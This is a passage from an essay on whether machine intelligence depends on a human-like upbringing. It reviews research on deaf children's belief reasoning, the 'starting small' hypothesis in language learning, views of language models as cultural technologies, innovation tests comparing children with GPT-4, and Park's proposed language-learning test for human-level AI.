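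Four people is a very small sample, and other evidence is mixed. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children whose language is delayed are also late to understand false beliefs, even on tasks with hardly any words. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study where the age at which deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict how well they did on harder tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. According to the review, that study's methods are questionable, partly because the tests were probably in writing.

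Upbringing has a large causal effect on the abilities that intelligence tests measure in people, but this doesn't show that a machine needs the same upbringing. A human brain is adapted to develop with a caregiver, much as the eye is adapted to develop in light, and an untrained network has no comparable adaptation. The deaf adults in Gagne and Coppola's study also lacked language, whereas a language model has been exposed to more of it than any child. If language itself teaches people to reason about beliefs, a model might learn some of this from text without having had a caregiver.

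### Starting small

Children grow while they learn, and their early limitations may help them. Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that a newborn's blurred sight and linked muscle movements make early learning simpler by leaving less to learn at once. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's related hypothesis that human babies spend their time watching their caregivers because they can't move around much, whereas young chimpanzees can soon explore alone.

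Elissa Newport applied this thinking to language in 1990, after finding that deaf people who had learned American Sign Language late often used complex signs as fixed wholes. She suggested that a small memory makes it easier to find the parts of a sign. Suppose a sign has three parts and its meaning has three parts. A learner who takes in everything could connect any of the seven combinations of sign parts with any of the seven combinations of meaning parts, which gives 49 possible connections. A learner who can hold only one part of each at a time has nine.

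Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea in 1993 with a small neural network that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed to learn the grammar when he trained it normally, but succeeded when he erased its memory every three or four words at first and then gradually lengthened the interval. However, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the experiment in 1999 and found that similar networks learned at least as well with full sentences and full memory from the beginning.

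Recent studies are also divided. Masato Mita and colleagues (2025) limited a small language model's memory early in training and slowly relaxed the limit. The model learned grammar better than models with a constant memory. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for a critical period by training models on one language and introducing another at different times. Starting the second language late did not make it harder to learn. The models behaved more like people only when the researchers made the models' connections harder to change partway through training.

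Gradual growth during childhood may help explain how children learn so much from so little, and why learning a language gets harder with age. Large language models learned grammar without such growth, so a machine doesn't need it for that ability.

### Two views of models trained on human writing

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that thinking of these models as intelligent agents is misleading. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others have learned. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. On this view, a chatbot that explains how to prepare nardoo is passing on a discovery the Yandruwandha made.

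The other view is that a model has received the products of social learning through human writing. Cecilia Heyes's *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) supports this view, although the book is about people. Heyes argues that culture passes on ways of thinking as well as facts. Her clearest example is reading, which gives children a new mental skill but is far too recent to have evolved. She thinks that imitation and the understanding of other minds are also largely cultural. If people's writing contains traces of how they reason, a network that learns to predict that writing may acquire some of their ways of thinking along with their facts.

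Both views can be partly true of the same system. A schoolteacher mostly passes on what other people discovered, and that doesn't make her any less intelligent. Unlike a textbook, she can answer a question nobody has asked before. Farrell and colleagues are right about where a model's knowledge comes from, but that doesn't show whether the model is more like the teacher or the textbook. To find out, researchers have to give it problems whose answers nobody has written down.

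Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). In one problem, someone without a compass has to draw a circle using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, adults about 96 per cent, GPT-4 about 76 per cent, and the oldest OpenAI model in the study less than 10 per cent. GPT-4 did about as well as people when asked which objects go together.

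These results are out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same test with the models of 2026. Even in the original study, GPT-4 was only about nine points behind the children, which could be partly chance in a study with 42 children. Each newer OpenAI model had also done much better than the one before. A related 2024 study, *MacGyver* by Yufei Tian and colleagues, used more than 1,600 problems that called for unusual uses of everyday objects. GPT-4 attempted a wider range of problems than individual people did, but it often proposed physically impossible steps.

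A repeat would need new problems, since models have probably trained on the teapot problem. Astra has already succeeded at unfamiliar games without instructions, which is evidence that a current model can do more than pass on what people have written, though the games didn't involve real objects.

### Learning a language as the test

In *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Park (2020) proposes judging machines by whether they can learn from others. He distinguishes behaviour that comes from instinct, from an animal's own experience and from the experience of others. For example, someone who has never tried cola may learn to like it by drinking it, or may decide to try it after a friend says that it is dark, fizzy and tastes good. Park defines human-level AI as an agent for which every possible experience has a description, in words or other symbols, that would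 change its later behaviour in the same way as the experience itself.

Nobody could check every experience, so Park proposes a simpler test. If an agent without language acquires part of a language in a suitable environment, he concludes that it has the capability for human-level intelligence. The environment matters because even a human baby won't learn to talk in a jungle with no people. A puppy won't learn even in a human family, because the puppy itself lacks something.

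A suitable environment includes caregivers. In Park's simulated nursery, an artificial baby cries when it is thirsty, and a mother character brings water and says "Water!" The program does not reward the baby for using the word correctly. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Human level intelligence test* describes a plan to film 100 mothers and children at play and let the simulated mother choose among the real mothers' recorded reactions. If 20 babies had touched a toy duck, she would have 20 possible responses when the artificial baby touched one. Park expected such a system to learn only a few first words.

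Passing the test would show that a system can connect words with what it senses and does, with roughly the kind of help a baby gets. This would be a real achievement and would tell us more about learning than a high score after pretraining. But Park's argument that a few words are enough is weak. He presents it as a proof by induction, in which an agent that can learn one description can learn the next, until it has learned them all. This assumes that the same ability works at every step, but "unless" may be much harder to learn than "water".

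The bonobo Kanzi is a likely counterexample. In the early 1980s he learned symbols on a keyboard without being trained, while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. At eight, he correctly followed about 70 per cent of several hundred new spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. Although he learned part of a language from people, he never came close to the abilities of an average adult human.

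Park's definition also excludes people, because nobody can ride a bicycle just from reading a perfect description of how to do it. But a chatbot can change its plans because of a description. If a user says that a guest once became ill after eating peanuts, it can leave peanuts off the menu. It still couldn't take Park's test, because the test is for agents that don't yet have a language.

The same network could take the test before training, but it would almost certainly fail, since current methods can't teach a network to talk from a few months with a caregiver. After pretraining, it could draft contracts, write programs and explain tax rules. Most intellectual work depends on having language and knowledge, however the worker acquired them. An employer doesn't ask whether an accountant learned her English from her mother or from books. Failing Park's test therefore matters little on the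 task reading. It matters more on the learning reading, because a child can learn her first words from a few people who talk to her while they feed, wash and play with her.
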